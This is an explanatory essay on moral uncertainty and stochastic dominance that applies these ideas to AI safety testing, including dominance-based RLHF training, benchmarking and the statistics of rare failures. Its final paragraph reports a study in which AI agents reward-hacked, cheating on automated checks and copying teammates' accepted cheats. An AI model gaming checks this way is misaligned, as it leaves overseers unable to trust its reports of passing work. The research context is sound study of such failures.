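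A deeper objection is that nihilism may also rule out the principle itself. Suppose a person is 60% confident that only physical things exist and that no claim about what anyone should do is true. "Choose the option that theories agree on" is such a claim, so they can be at most 40% confident in it, and it is unclear why they should follow a principle they think is probably false. Tarsney answers that at least one principle of rational choice must apply to people whether or not they believe it. Brian Weatherson has argued that without such a principle, someone unsure of a rule would need a further rule for handling that uncertainty, and so on without end. Avoiding this regress is a reason to want such a principle, but it does not show that agreement among theories is the right one.

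Acts beyond duty cause a similar difficulty. Suppose someone could spend $500 on a television or give it to charity, and is unsure whether giving is a duty or merely admirable. If giving is at least as good either way, and better on one theory, they are rationally required to give, even if they are almost sure it is optional. Critics can respond that the reasons for an admirable act need not be stronger overall, since the donor's own interests also count. If some theory says the two options cannot be compared, agreement among the theories cannot rank them. Tarsney replies that people generally admire a donor who gives away 5% of their income and don't regard the gift as a mistake, which suggests that the reasons for giving are stronger overall.

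A theory might accept this and still say that people may always put themselves first, whatever the balance of reasons. That would directly contradict the agreement principle. Tarsney finds such a theory less plausible than nihilism, because being rationally required to do something seems to mean having most reason to do it. The argument still doesn't oblige people to give everything away, because the requirement stops where giving more might be worse overall (Tarsney 2017, *Rationality and Moral Risk*). A developer could use the same reasoning to justify funding safety tests that are probably beyond its duty, but only while it is sure that the money would not do more good elsewhere.

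### Adding up the verdicts of different theories

Theories often disagree, and many philosophers would then weigh them by expected choiceworthiness, which works like expected utility but averages over theories instead of outcomes:

EC(A) = Σ P(T) × C_T(A)

Here P(T) is the credence in theory T, and C_T(A) is the choiceworthiness of A under T.

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who could donate to a malaria charity or help close family. The winner has 40% credence in an impartial theory, under which the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10. The other 60% is in a theory that gives family special weight, under which the charity scores 40 and the family 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the family's is 40, so the winner should give to the charity.

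Neither dominance test settles this choice, because the theories disagree and the family has a 60% chance of scoring at least 60, compared with 40% for the charity. If the impartial theory had a credence of 50% or more, the charity would stochastically dominate (own calculation). Expected choiceworthiness can favour the less probable theory because it accounts for the stakes. Its disadvantage is what Makins and others call swamping, where a theory that a person thinks almost certainly false determines the choice because it assigns enormous stakes. When two theories conflict over two options, stochastic dominance never favours the less probable theory, though it often gives no answer.

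Weighing theories can also select an option that no theory ranks first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. One is a partial cure. Of the other two, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The doctor should clearly prescribe the partial cure, even though it is certain not to be the best drug. Similarly, a limited release of an AI system could be second best on every moral theory and still be the most sensible choice. A rule that requires all theories to agree cannot favour limited release over full release if even one theory ranks full release higher.

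As with averaging different people's utilities, the difficulty is matching the scales. Makins, citing the philosopher Stefan Riedener, notes that a theory has a suitable scale if its ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but the size of its units is still arbitrary. If we multiply the family theory's scores by more than 33, the lottery winner should help the family instead (own calculation). Neither theory determines which version the winner should use.

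Tarsney illustrates the same problem with a person torn between Kantian ethics, which forbids killing one innocent person to save others, and utilitarianism, which permits it if it saves enough people. Anyone who weighs the two theories seems committed to an exact number of lives, perhaps 27.38, at which killing becomes permissible. It is hard to see what could make that number correct, or how anyone could know it.

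To use expected choiceworthiness, a person must be able to compare the size of a difference under one theory with the size of a difference under another, which MacAskill and colleagues call unit-comparability. Stochastic dominance instead needs level-comparability, the ability to say that one option under one theory is more choiceworthy than another option under another theory. If the lottery winner gives each theory a credence of 50%, the charity dominates. Adding 2,000 to both of the family theory's scores doesn't change which option has the higher expected choiceworthiness, but the charity no longer dominates, because the family now has the highest score (own calculation). A person who can compare only units therefore cannot use stochastic dominance.

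Jennifer Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* reviews several ways of matching units between theories. Ross takes a case that the theories agree on and uses the difference in choiceworthiness there as the common unit. Tarsney uses a shared source of value, such as pleasure. Ted Lockhart gives every theory the same maximum and minimum in each decision. With only two options, this means always following the more probable theory, so the lottery winner should help the family (own calculation). These methods can therefore give opposite advice, and choosing among them is a further judgment about how much each theory should count.

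Carr has also proposed that people skip theories and assign probabilities directly to how choiceworthy each option really is. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that they still need a reason to use the same unit for each possibility. Someone who cannot decide between two philosophers' views on eating fish doesn't have such a reason just because each view comes with a list of numbers. A person whose own intuitions conflict can have one. Aboodi's character Inti scores eating fish at +1 if animal suffering is negligible and −6 if it matters as much as human suffering, and avoiding fish at −1 either way. She chose all the numbers on one scale, so it makes sense for her to average them. At even odds, eating fish averages −2.5 and avoiding it −1, so she should avoid it. Neither option dominates (own calculation). Managers who are unsure of their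 own values are in Inti's position, but a committee whose members follow different moral traditions is not.

Some moral theories may only rank options, without implying how much better one is than another. Carr doubts that many serious theories are like this. A theory that ranks giving $5,000 to charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, should also imply that the bombing is far worse and that giving one dollar less hardly matters. If a theory does only provide a ranking, Carr expects the usable rules to forbid little more than dominated options.

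### Whether moral uncertainty should affect choices

Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden deny that a person's uncertainty about basic moral principles affects what they ought to do. Harman argues that if moral beliefs had this effect, people who acted on false but justified moral beliefs would escape blame, and they do not. In one of her examples, Max kills innocent people for his Mafia family because he sincerely believes that loyalty requires it, and he is plainly to blame. Weatherson objects to the motive involved, because he thinks it is a moral defect to care about doing the right thing as such rather than about the people affected.

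In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney replies that Max could act rationally and still deserve blame, since the standards for blame and rational choice may differ. One shocking case also cannot show that false moral beliefs never excuse anyone. Moral theories disagree about which motives are good, so a person unsure which theory is true can't use a claim about good motives to decide whether their uncertainty matters. Tarsney adds that the deniers leave people with no way to decide. Someone told to follow the true theory must either act on their best guess, which means using their moral beliefs, or choose arbitrarily.

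The example of Petunia supports Tarsney, because it would be odd if a possibly forgotten promise affected what one should do but a possibly invalid one did not. The deniers may still be right that nobody should treat moral theories exactly like weather forecasts. But a committee doesn't have to settle this question before acting on its members' agreement. If each member is sure of a different theory and all the theories favour the same option, choosing it respects everyone's view.

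### How often moral theories agree about AI safety

Moral theories are most likely to agree when a safety measure adds little cost. If a company can fix a known flaw at no cost, or choose the more effective of two equally expensive testing programmes, hardly any serious theory favours the alternative. Tarsney makes a similar point about charity. It is debatable whether a billionaire must give away $1 million, but if the choice is between giving it to an art museum and giving it to a programme that saves lives, it is hard to believe the museum has the stronger claim.

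Theories disagree much more about whether to launch a powerful system, delay it or ban it, partly because they treat future generations and consent differently. Utilitarianism makes agreement especially difficult because it ranks nearly every pair of options, including many that other theories leave to personal choice. Tarsney points out that, for anyone who gives utilitarianism some credence, agreement among theories cannot require an option that fails to maximise utility. It can therefore require a costly safety measure only if the measure passes a utilitarian cost-benefit test, however strongly every other theory supports it.

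Full agreement is rarer still if people should keep some credence in almost every theory. Tarsney thinks they should never be completely certain that one option is at least as good as another, and so treats arguments from agreement as approximations that work when the opposing theories are very improbable. Stochastic dominance can allow for a little dissent. Suppose theories with 99% of a person's credence all place an audit at the same level and skipping it at the same lower level. A theory with the other 1% can then block the audit's dominance only by placing the audit below the lower level or skipping it above the higher one (own calculation). A theory on which delaying a cure is the worst possible wrong could do this if the audit would delay one. The person would then need another way to limit the influence of a 1% credence, such as the voting and bargaining methods that a later section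 compares.

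## How background uncertainty can create dominance

When neither of two options stochastically dominates the other, adding the same large, independent uncertainty to both can make one dominate, even though uncertainty usually makes options harder to compare.

Suppose a hospital could use an AI tool that has a 90% chance of saving two extra patients and a 10% chance of causing ten extra deaths. On average, the tool saves 0.8 more lives than going without it. Neither option dominates, because the tool is more likely to save at least two extra lives but less likely to avoid extra deaths. But the managers may care about how many people in the region survive overall, which also depends on epidemics, accidents and other things the tool does not affect. That total is uncertain with or without the tool, and the tool may give a higher chance of reaching at least any given total.

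For any total x, the tool lifts the total from below x to at least x if it works and the background (everything else) falls short of x by up to 2. It drops the total from at least x to below x if it fails and the background exceeds x by less than 10. If all background totals near x were equally likely, the help would outweigh the harm by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same figures that make the tool's average effect positive. The tool is most likely to reduce the chance of reaching x when x is very low, because the background is then more likely to be just above x than just below it.

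### Testing the tails

Laplace noise has a peak in the middle and tails that fall exponentially on both sides. Its chance of ending at x or below is

G(x) = ½ × e^(x/s) for x up to 0, and 1 − ½ × e^(−x/s) for x above 0

The scale s sets how wide the noise is. Without the tool, the chance of a total of x or below is G(x). With the tool, it is

0.1 × G(x + 10) + 0.9 × G(x − 2)

The tool dominates if this is never above G(x) and is below it somewhere. When x is −10 or lower, dividing by G(x) leaves a number that is the same for every x:

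0.1 × e^(10/s) + 0.9 × e^(−2/s)

At a scale of 10, the sum is 0.1 × e^1 + 0.9 × e^(−0.2), or about 1.009, which is above 1. The tool therefore makes every very low total slightly more likely, so it does not dominate. At a scale of 20, the sum is about 0.979, so the tool passes the test. The table shows this check at levels in the tails and the middle (own calculation).

| Chance of this total or below | Scale 10, no tool | Scale 10, tool | Scale 20, no tool | Scale 20, tool |
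|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 6.77% | 6.83% | 18.39% | 18.01% |
| −10 | 18.39% | 18.55% | 30.33% | 29.70% |
| −5 | 30.33% | 29.31% | 38.94% | 37.82% |
| 0 | 50.00% | 45.00% | 50.00% | 47.69% |
| +2 | 59.06% | 53.49% | 54.76% | 52.26% |
| +10 | 81.61% | 79.10% | 69.67% | 68.00% |

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) prove in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that accepting a gamble with a positive average dominates refusing it if the gamble's riskiness is no larger than the size of the background. This condition covers all the levels at once. They measure the riskiness of a gamble X by the number R that solves E[e^(−X/R)] = 1, an index due to Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano. They measure the size of the background by how slowly its density rises from the left, which for Laplace noise is the scale. For the hospital's tool, R is about 10.8, so the tool dominates at any scale above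 that (own calculation).

### A higher average is enough

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) proved the general theorem in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. For any X and Y with finite averages, if X's average is higher, there is some noise Z, independent of both, such that X + Z first-order dominates Y + Z. Conversely, no independent noise can make an option with a lower or equal average dominate. Adding further independent noise to Z preserves the ranking. A single Z can also rank all the gambles in a finite list if they have different averages and finite moments of every order.

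The proof starts from the difference between the two cumulative distributions after adding the noise:

P(Y + Z ≤ x) − P(X + Z ≤ x) = ∫ [F_Y(t) − F_X(t)] × f_Z(x − t) dt

Here f_Z is the density of the noise. The bracket may be negative at some levels, but its total area is X's average minus Y's, which is positive. If f_Z were flat, the whole expression would therefore be positive. No probability density can be flat everywhere, so we need one that changes slowly enough at every x. Pomatto and colleagues construct one by adding a random number of further terms, usually zero, to normal (bell-curve) noise.

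For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, their noise has a standard deviation of $3,525. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about $85 would also create dominance (own calculation). The theorem guarantees only that some noise will create dominance, so whether a real background is wide enough depends heavily on its shape.

In the second-order version, X and Y have equal averages and finite variances. If X has the lower variance, there is independent noise Z for which X + Z second-order dominates Y + Z. The earlier lotteries, one on 0, 2, 4 or 6 and the other on 0.1, 3 or 5.9, both average 3, and second-order dominance does not rank them without noise. The first has the lower variance, so it dominates once suitable noise is added to both. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (Guan, Zou and Hu, 2026) extends the theorem to third and higher orders,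 where the comparison turns to measures such as skewness.

### Why ordinary noise may fail

Background noise with a lowest possible value cannot make the hospital's tool dominate. If the background can never fall below −100, the total without the tool can't either, but the total with it can reach −110.

Normal noise has no lowest value, but its tails fall too fast for the tool to dominate. A normal background with a standard deviation of 30 is slightly wider than Laplace noise at scale 20, for which the tool does dominate. Yet the chance of a total of −120 or below is about 0.0032% without the tool and 0.0034% with it (own calculation). A wider normal distribution moves this failure further into the tail but doesn't remove it. Mu and colleagues show that normal noise can be enough if all outcomes below some floor count as equally bad, as they might for an investor whose losses are capped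 by bankruptcy. With a floor at −100, a standard deviation of 34 would be enough for the tool to dominate (own calculation). Their general result for comparing two gambles, rather than a gamble and a sure thing, requires noise whose tails fall slowly on both sides.

Very cautious people have to accept the tool only if they also accept that dominated options are wrong when expected utilities are infinite. For example, someone with the utility function −e^(−x/10) would refuse the tool without background noise, because its expected utility is −1.009, compared with −1 for a sure 0. This seems to be a counterexample to the theorem, since independent noise multiplies both figures by the same number and so should not change the person's mind. But with Laplace noise at scale 20 that number is infinite, and both options have an expected utility of minus infinity (own calculation). Expected utility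 then gives this person no reason to refuse or accept the tool.

### Uncertainty about the value of the whole world

Tarsney found the effect independently and, in *Exceeding Expectations*, applies it to people who care at least partly about the total value in the world. These people do not know how much value the world contains apart from their own choice, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty is large enough for dominance to settle most ordinary decisions.

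The argument has four conditions. The background must be independent of which option people choose and of how that option turns out. The value of the outcome must be the sum of the background and what the choice itself produces. The density of the background must never fall faster than some fixed exponential rate. Finally, the background must be wide compared with what is at stake. Tarsney proves that one option dominates another whenever

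expected upside / expected downside > the largest ratio between background densities at points no further apart than the range of payoffs

Before the background is added, the upside is the area where the first option has a higher chance of reaching each level, and the downside is the area where it has a lower chance. For the hospital's tool, the upside is 1.8, the downside is 1, and the range is 12. This test guarantees dominance only when the background's scale is at least about 20.4, but the tool already dominates from about 10.8 (own calculation).

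Modest background uncertainty can settle some choices that the earlier tests could not. Neither first- nor second-order dominance ranked a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives above a 51% chance of saving ten. Adding background Laplace noise with a scale of three lives to both options makes the 50% chance of saving 1,000 dominant (own calculation).

Tarsney's main examples use a Laplace background that is 95% likely to lie within 500 lives of its centre. An act has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance, p, of saving either two or 2,000 lives. The last row extends the example (own calculation).

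| Lives saved if the act succeeds | Average is positive when p is above | Act dominates doing nothing when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.226% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30047% |
| Any larger number | Closer to 0% as the number grows | About 0.30047% |

When the possible gain is small, dominance requires almost the same choices as maximising the average. But with 2,000 lives at stake, the act dominates only if its probability of success is at least about twelve times what it needs for a positive average.

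### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Increasing a prize does not help much beyond a certain point, because a prize with probability p can raise the chance of reaching any total by at most p. The 50% risk of causing a death lowers the chance of reaching some totals by about 0.15%, so a prize with a lower probability than that cannot make the act dominate, however large it is (own calculation). A large enough prize can still make the average positive for any p above zero.

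This matters for arguments about extinction. Tarsney quotes Bostrom's estimate that Earth's future might contain the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. If people maximise the average, even a minute reduction in extinction risk then outweighs saving a billion people now. Tarsney thinks people may choose such long shots but need not. If the alternative is to save s lives for certain, a long shot cannot dominate when its probability is much below

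s / the interquartile range of the background

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the distribution. If ten lives are at stake and the range is a billion, the threshold is about one in 100 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction would probably dominate saving 100 lives if the range were well above 100 billion.

The same reasoning applies to the St Petersburg game, which has a 50% chance of paying 2 and an endless series of larger prizes, each double the one before and half as likely. The average payoff is infinite, so someone who maximises the average should pay any finite price to play. Dominance makes playing mandatory only up to some finite price, which rises as the background uncertainty gets wider.

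A wide background makes dominance more demanding about long shots as well as ordinary choices. Tarsney accepts this because the case for avoiding dominated options is stronger than intuitions about which probabilities are too small to matter. As a result, though, dominance leaves a particular gamble optional only if the background is narrow enough.

Wide background uncertainty also creates a problem for absolutists. In the earlier Petunia example, suppose breaking the promise is infinitely bad, keeping it is worth +5, and the game is worth +20. With Laplace noise at scale 100, keeping the promise dominates if the promise is at least 14% likely to be binding. At a scale of a billion, the threshold falls to about 1.5 in 100 million (own calculation), which brings back much of the paralysis that dominance was supposed to avoid.

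### How wide the background is

Tarsney puts the interquartile range of the world's total value at a billion lives or more. Nobody knows how large the universe is, how many beings with good or bad lives it contains, or whether their lives are good on average. Even on Earth, past vertebrates probably number more than 10^21, and their average welfare is very uncertain.

There are also reasons to expect the tails to fall slowly. If they fell quickly, people would have to be increasingly confident in distinguishing nearly identical extremes, such as a total of minus 18 trillion and a total one unit lower. And if someone gives any credence to a distribution with slowly falling tails, the tails of their overall distribution will eventually fall slowly too.

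The whole background distribution has to fall slowly, including the region before the heavy tail takes over. This is why Tarsney requires a wide background as well as slowly falling tails. Suppose someone is nearly certain that the background is normal with a standard deviation of 30, but gives one-in-a-billion credence to Laplace noise at scale 20. The Laplace part hardly affects the chance of a total below −120, so the hospital's tool still fails there (own calculation).

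### When AI affects the background

Launching a superintelligence could violate the independence condition, since the launch might determine most of what happens afterwards. The rest of Earth's future would then depend on the launch, so the background uncertainty would have to come from things the launch cannot affect, such as the past or places no civilisation from Earth will ever reach.

The background uncertainty would also have to be much wider. Suppose a launch has a 90% chance of a gain worth two billion lives and a 10% chance of a loss worth ten billion. With a Laplace background, launching dominates only if the interquartile range is at least 15 billion lives (own calculation), so Tarsney's minimum of one billion would not be enough. If the loss included all future generations, the range would have to be far larger.

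Even when an option doesn't change the background, it may be more likely to fail when things are already going badly. Suppose the hospital's tool fails exactly when the background is in its worst 10%, perhaps because epidemics overload it. At scale 20, the chance of a total below about −46 is 5% without the tool and 8.2% with it, so the tool no longer dominates, although its average is still 0.8 (own calculation). The same problem might arise with AI systems if they were most likely to cause a catastrophe during a war or after other safeguards had failed.

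The argument applies better to small decisions about AI. When a company chooses between two testing programmes that might each save a few lives, most of the world's value clearly does not depend on the choice. The argument therefore gives more support to maximising lives saved in ordinary safety work than to any answer about whether to launch superintelligence.

### People with different scales

Background uncertainty helps people who measure value on the same scale but have different attitudes to risk. Their utility can be any increasing function of total value, so Tarsney's result also applies to people who follow Buchak's theory and respect dominance. But they must agree on how the effects of a choice add to the background value. Someone who cares about average welfare, or who thinks the value of a life depends on how many other people exist, may have no scale on which effects add in this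 way.

A wide background can make disagreement worse between people whose scales differ. Suppose one manager counts the tool's possible harm as −10, and a colleague counts it as −20 because deaths caused by a machine seem twice as bad, which makes the tool's average −0.2 for the colleague. When the noise's scale exceeds about 103, using the tool dominates for the manager, and doing without it dominates for the colleague (own calculation). Without the background, either could have accepted the other's choice as reflecting a reasonable attitude to risk.

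Tarsney argues that people can still use the result if they give weight to promises, friendship or virtue as well as total welfare, provided that these considerations can be added together and are small compared with the background uncertainty. The argument also partly applies to people who care only about their family or village, since the welfare of those groups is uncertain too.

### Whether distant facts should settle local choices

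Uncertainty about beings in distant galaxies could decide whether a hospital should use an AI tool, which seems odd. Tarsney responds to this worry with the example of Methuselah, the only conscious being in the universe. Methuselah can have 100 more years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years and a 90% chance of none. Either choice seems reasonable. Tarsney then adds a box that will give Methuselah a random number of further happy or unhappy years, whichever option he chooses. The number is drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000. For any possible total, the gamble now gives him a better chance of doing at least that well, so he has a clear reason to choose it.

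The example is convincing for someone who cares about the total, but less so for someone who wants to make a difference, because the box does not change what Methuselah's own choice adds. A manager who wants to save patients, rather than to live in a world with more happy people, can leave what happens in distant galaxies out of the outcomes they compare.

Others may hold that a choice should never depend on things it cannot affect, a principle philosophers call separability. This principle is very restrictive when combined with dominance. Pomatto and colleagues consider rules that assign each gamble an equivalent sure amount, respect dominance, and value two independent gambles together at the sum of their separate values. They prove that the only such rule (for gambles with finite moments of every order) values every gamble at its average. Someone who wanted to refuse a tiny chance of a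 vast payoff would have to give up one of these requirements. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* covers related arguments, including one that dominance is inconsistent with a general form of separability.

Few people seem to take background uncertainty into account. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of wealthy bank clients in which 71% turned down a hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Accepting would dominate refusing if the uncertainty in their other wealth followed a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least $7,784. For comparison, the value of $100,000 in a stock index fund has a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. The clients who refused were probably judging the bet in isolation, although some may have had other reasons.

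### Using dominance as the whole theory

Tarsney goes further and proposes that an option is rational if and only if no other option dominates it. The September 2019 version of Tarsney's paper presented dominance as a general decision theory, and the August 2020 version defends the same proposal. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls this complete replacement of expected value "absurd" and recommends dominance as a backup when expected values fail.

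In one of Tarsney's examples, two options each have a 45% chance of an infinitely good world and a 45% chance of an infinitely bad one. In the remaining 10% of cases, the first option is worth 10 and the second is worth 11. Neither option has a defined average value, but the second stochastically dominates the first.

Tarsney's proposal also fits a later argument against forbidding long shots altogether. A *Summary* of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes someone who always prefers a small improvement in every outcome to a small chance of something astronomically better. Given some plausible assumptions, a series of such choices can leave this person with a gamble they consider worse than the one they started with. If long shots are optional, no one is required to make that series of choices. But a group choosing between saving lives now and slightly reducing extinction risk would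 still need another way to decide.

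## Testing dominance on AI systems

The forecasts in the earlier examples were either invented or based on simple models. Developers can get better evidence about an AI system's everyday behaviour by running the system thousands of times, scoring every result and comparing the distributions of scores. Researchers have used such comparisons to train language models and to rank them.

### Training a model against a reference

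Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a scoring model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses with high scores. Safe RLHF, a version from 2023, uses one scoring model for helpfulness and another for harm. Training raises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. But average harm can stay below the limit even if a few responses are extremely harmful.

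Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of harm instead. They want the new model to be no more harmful than a reference model at every level:

Q_new(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q from 0 to 1

Here Q(q) is the harm score that a share q of a model's responses do not exceed, so only the worst 10% of responses score above Q(0.9). This is first-order dominance, where lower scores are better.

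Most pairs of models would leave each other undominated, so the method relaxes the condition. It adds up the gaps in the new model's favour and requires the total to reach a target κ, which the experiments set at 10:

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ, taken over q from 0 to 1

This relaxed constraint does not guarantee dominance, because it ignores every level at which the new model is worse. Suppose training lowers the harm score by 12 points across the best 90% of responses and raises it by 200 points across the worst 10%. The gaps in the new model's favour total 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so it passes, even though its average harm rises by 9.2 points. Any model that lowers average harm by 10 points also passes, because the gaps in its favour add up to at least its net improvement. In this basic form, the constraint is therefore looser than the limit on average harm that it replaces (own calculation).

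Chittepu and colleagues make the constraint stricter about bad responses by giving some levels more weight. The model in the example fails if all the weight is on the worst 10%, because it improves nothing there. Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the weighted gaps in the new model's favour, minus those against it, equal the fall in a corresponding measure of risk, which is expected shortfall when all the weight is on the worst 10%. The constraint guarantees a fall of κ only if there are no gaps against the new model, but they say these gaps typically shrink towards zero during training.

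Training also needs to know how a change in the model's responses would change the total gap. For this the method uses optimal transport, which here means matching new responses to reference responses so that the total gap is as small as possible. The gap between a new response with harm x and a reference response with harm y is max(y − x, 0). The best matching pairs the least harmful response in each set, then the next least harmful, and so on, much like the numbered tickets in the release example. If three new responses score −8, 0 and 5 and three reference responses score −4, 1 and 3, the paired gaps are 4, 1 and 0, which average about 1.67. The new model's worst response is two points more harmful than the reference model's, but that pair counts as 0 and does not lower the average (own calculation).

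Finding the exact plan is slow when there are many responses. The method therefore adds a small term that favours spreading each response over several matches, which makes the problem smooth. Sinkhorn iteration then solves it by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of the table of matches until their totals fit the two distributions. The solution gives a gradient, which measures how much the total gap would grow if the harm score at each level fell. Training turns this gradient into a bonus for less harmful responses, and raises the bonus while the model misses the target and lowers it once the model exceeds the target.

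### What the training achieved

Chittepu and colleagues tried seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The reference was the same model after basic training to follow instructions. They also trained a Safe RLHF model, using the same scoring models, and limited average harm to −10, about 10 points below the reference's average. The harm-scoring model classified 55% of the reference model's responses as safe, compared with 93% of the Safe RLHF model's.

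The last two columns of the table compare the new models with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which response was less harmful. The remaining comparisons were ties. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Levels given weight | Responses judged safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
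|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Around the 90% level | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst 10% only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| More for worse levels (linear) | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| More for worse levels (power) | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| More for worse levels (exponential) | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| More for worse levels (Wang's insurance formula) | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

Five of the seven versions had a higher share of safe responses than Safe RLHF. The other two had a lower share, but their results varied widely between runs. HarmBench is the more useful check, because the harm scores in the first column come from the same scoring model that guided the training. Five versions did better than Safe RLHF there, and all seven clearly beat the reference.

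These results do not show that any version dominates Safe RLHF. The version trained on the worst 10% was less harmful than Safe RLHF in that range but more harmful on average, so neither dominates the other at first or second order (own calculation). It also lost more of the helpfulness comparisons. Four of the other versions, including the one that weighted all levels equally, were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

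### Ranking models on several measures at once

The use of second-order dominance to rank language models goes back to Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. They built on earlier first-order tests for comparing neural networks. A language model has many scores, for accuracy, toxicity and so on, and these have no common unit. Nitsure and colleagues convert each score to a percentile among the responses of all the models under comparison, and then combine the percentiles:

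R = F₁^λ₁ × F₂^λ₂ × … × F_N^λ_N

Here F_i is the response's percentile on measure i, as a number between 0 and 1, and the user chooses weights λ_i that add up to 1. With equal weights, a response at the 90th percentile for helpfulness and the 10th for safety scores 0.3, which is worse than the 0.5 for a response at the 50th percentile on both. If helpfulness gets 90% of the weight, the first response scores about 0.72 and ranks higher (own calculation).

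Percentiles make measures with different units comparable, but they don't show how much worse one response is than another. On a single measure, a catastrophic response can score at most 0.01 below a response at the 1st percentile. Adding another model to the comparison can also change a response's score (own calculation).

The test then compares each model's average R over its worst 1% of responses, its worst 2%, and so on. When two models' curves of these averages cross, Nitsure and colleagues calculate a violation ratio, the share of the total squared gap between the curves that comes from where a model does worse than its rival. The ratio is 0 if the model dominates and 1 if its rival does. Averaging each model's ratios against all its rivals ranks all the models, even when none dominates another.

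They ranked 12 models this way, using eight automatic measures of how well responses followed instructions. Flan-T5, an early Google model, came close to last, but it came sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard method that counts how often a model beats the others but not how badly it loses. In a second experiment, five models completed 20,000 prompts ten times each and were scored for six kinds of toxicity. MPT-30B ranked first and the largest Llama 2 model last. Falcon-40B ranked fourth when the scores covered only the completions, but second when they included the prompts. The models are long out of date, but Falcon's change in rank shows how much a ranking can depend on the technical choice of what to score.

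In 2024 some of the same researchers, led by Igor Melnyk, used optimal transport to train models towards better distributions of reward. Chittepu and colleagues adapted that approach from reward to harm. In 2025 Ali Farajzadeh and colleagues proposed a form of dominance for imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying demonstrations.

### "Not shown to be worse" and "shown to dominate"

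A sample of responses gives only an estimate of each distribution, so a dominance claim needs a statistical test. The test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption rejected only if the data are strong evidence against it. If the null hypothesis is that model A dominates model B, a small sample will rarely lead to its rejection, and a developer who reports that A passed has shown only that the data are not strong evidence against dominance. If the null hypothesis is that A does not dominate B, the developer needs strong evidence to claim dominance, which a small sample rarely provides.

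Suppose one AI model does severe harm in 2% of its responses and another in 1%. With 500 responses from each, a standard test at the 5% level would fail to detect the difference more than half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 1,800 responses from each model (own calculation). A company that tested only 500 responses from each and found no significant difference could easily release the more dangerous model.

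Exact dominance is hard to establish because A must do at least as well as B at every level. At any level where the two models are equally good, chance alone will put B ahead about half the time. Nitsure and colleagues therefore test for approximate dominance. Their null hypothesis is that A's violation ratio is above some tolerance, and they reject it only if the observed ratio is far enough below that tolerance. They estimate the sampling error by resampling the data 1,000 times. They also make each test stricter when there are more pairs to compare. With 12 models there are 66 pairs, so keeping the overall chance of error to 5% leaves less than 0.1% for each test (own calculation).

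The tolerance can let a system pass despite a serious failure. Suppose A scores one point higher than B on 99.9% of responses and ten points lower on the remaining 0.1%. The first-order violation ratio is then about 0.09 (own calculation), so A passes at a tolerance of 0.25 but fails at 0.08. The experiments use both tolerances.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) also requires evidence that a new model is safe before accepting it. Its method uses held-out data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the trained model's average harm, and accepts the model only if the bound is within a set limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Rejecting a model by default is sensible, but the bound covers only average harm. It also assumes that the sample average follows a roughly normal distribution, which can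 be badly wrong when rare responses cause most of the harm.

### Failures too rare to observe

The hardest part of dominance to test is the requirement that the better option have no higher chance of the worst outcome. Suppose a system has an unknown failure rate p and completes n independent trials without failing. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

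(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n (own calculation). Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

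Developers can run a chatbot three million times, but they cannot repeat a launch. In the release example, withholding has a 0.5% chance of disaster. Showing by trials alone that staged release is no more dangerous would take about 600 staged releases without a disaster (own calculation). Developers therefore need other evidence about a launch, such as an understanding of how the system works.

The rule also assumes independent trials, and AI agents that work together may not fail independently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check). Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with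 2% of the others. If all 256 agents in a network always failed together, three million clean runs would equal only about 11,700 independent trials, and the bound would be one in 3,900 instead of one in a million (own calculation).

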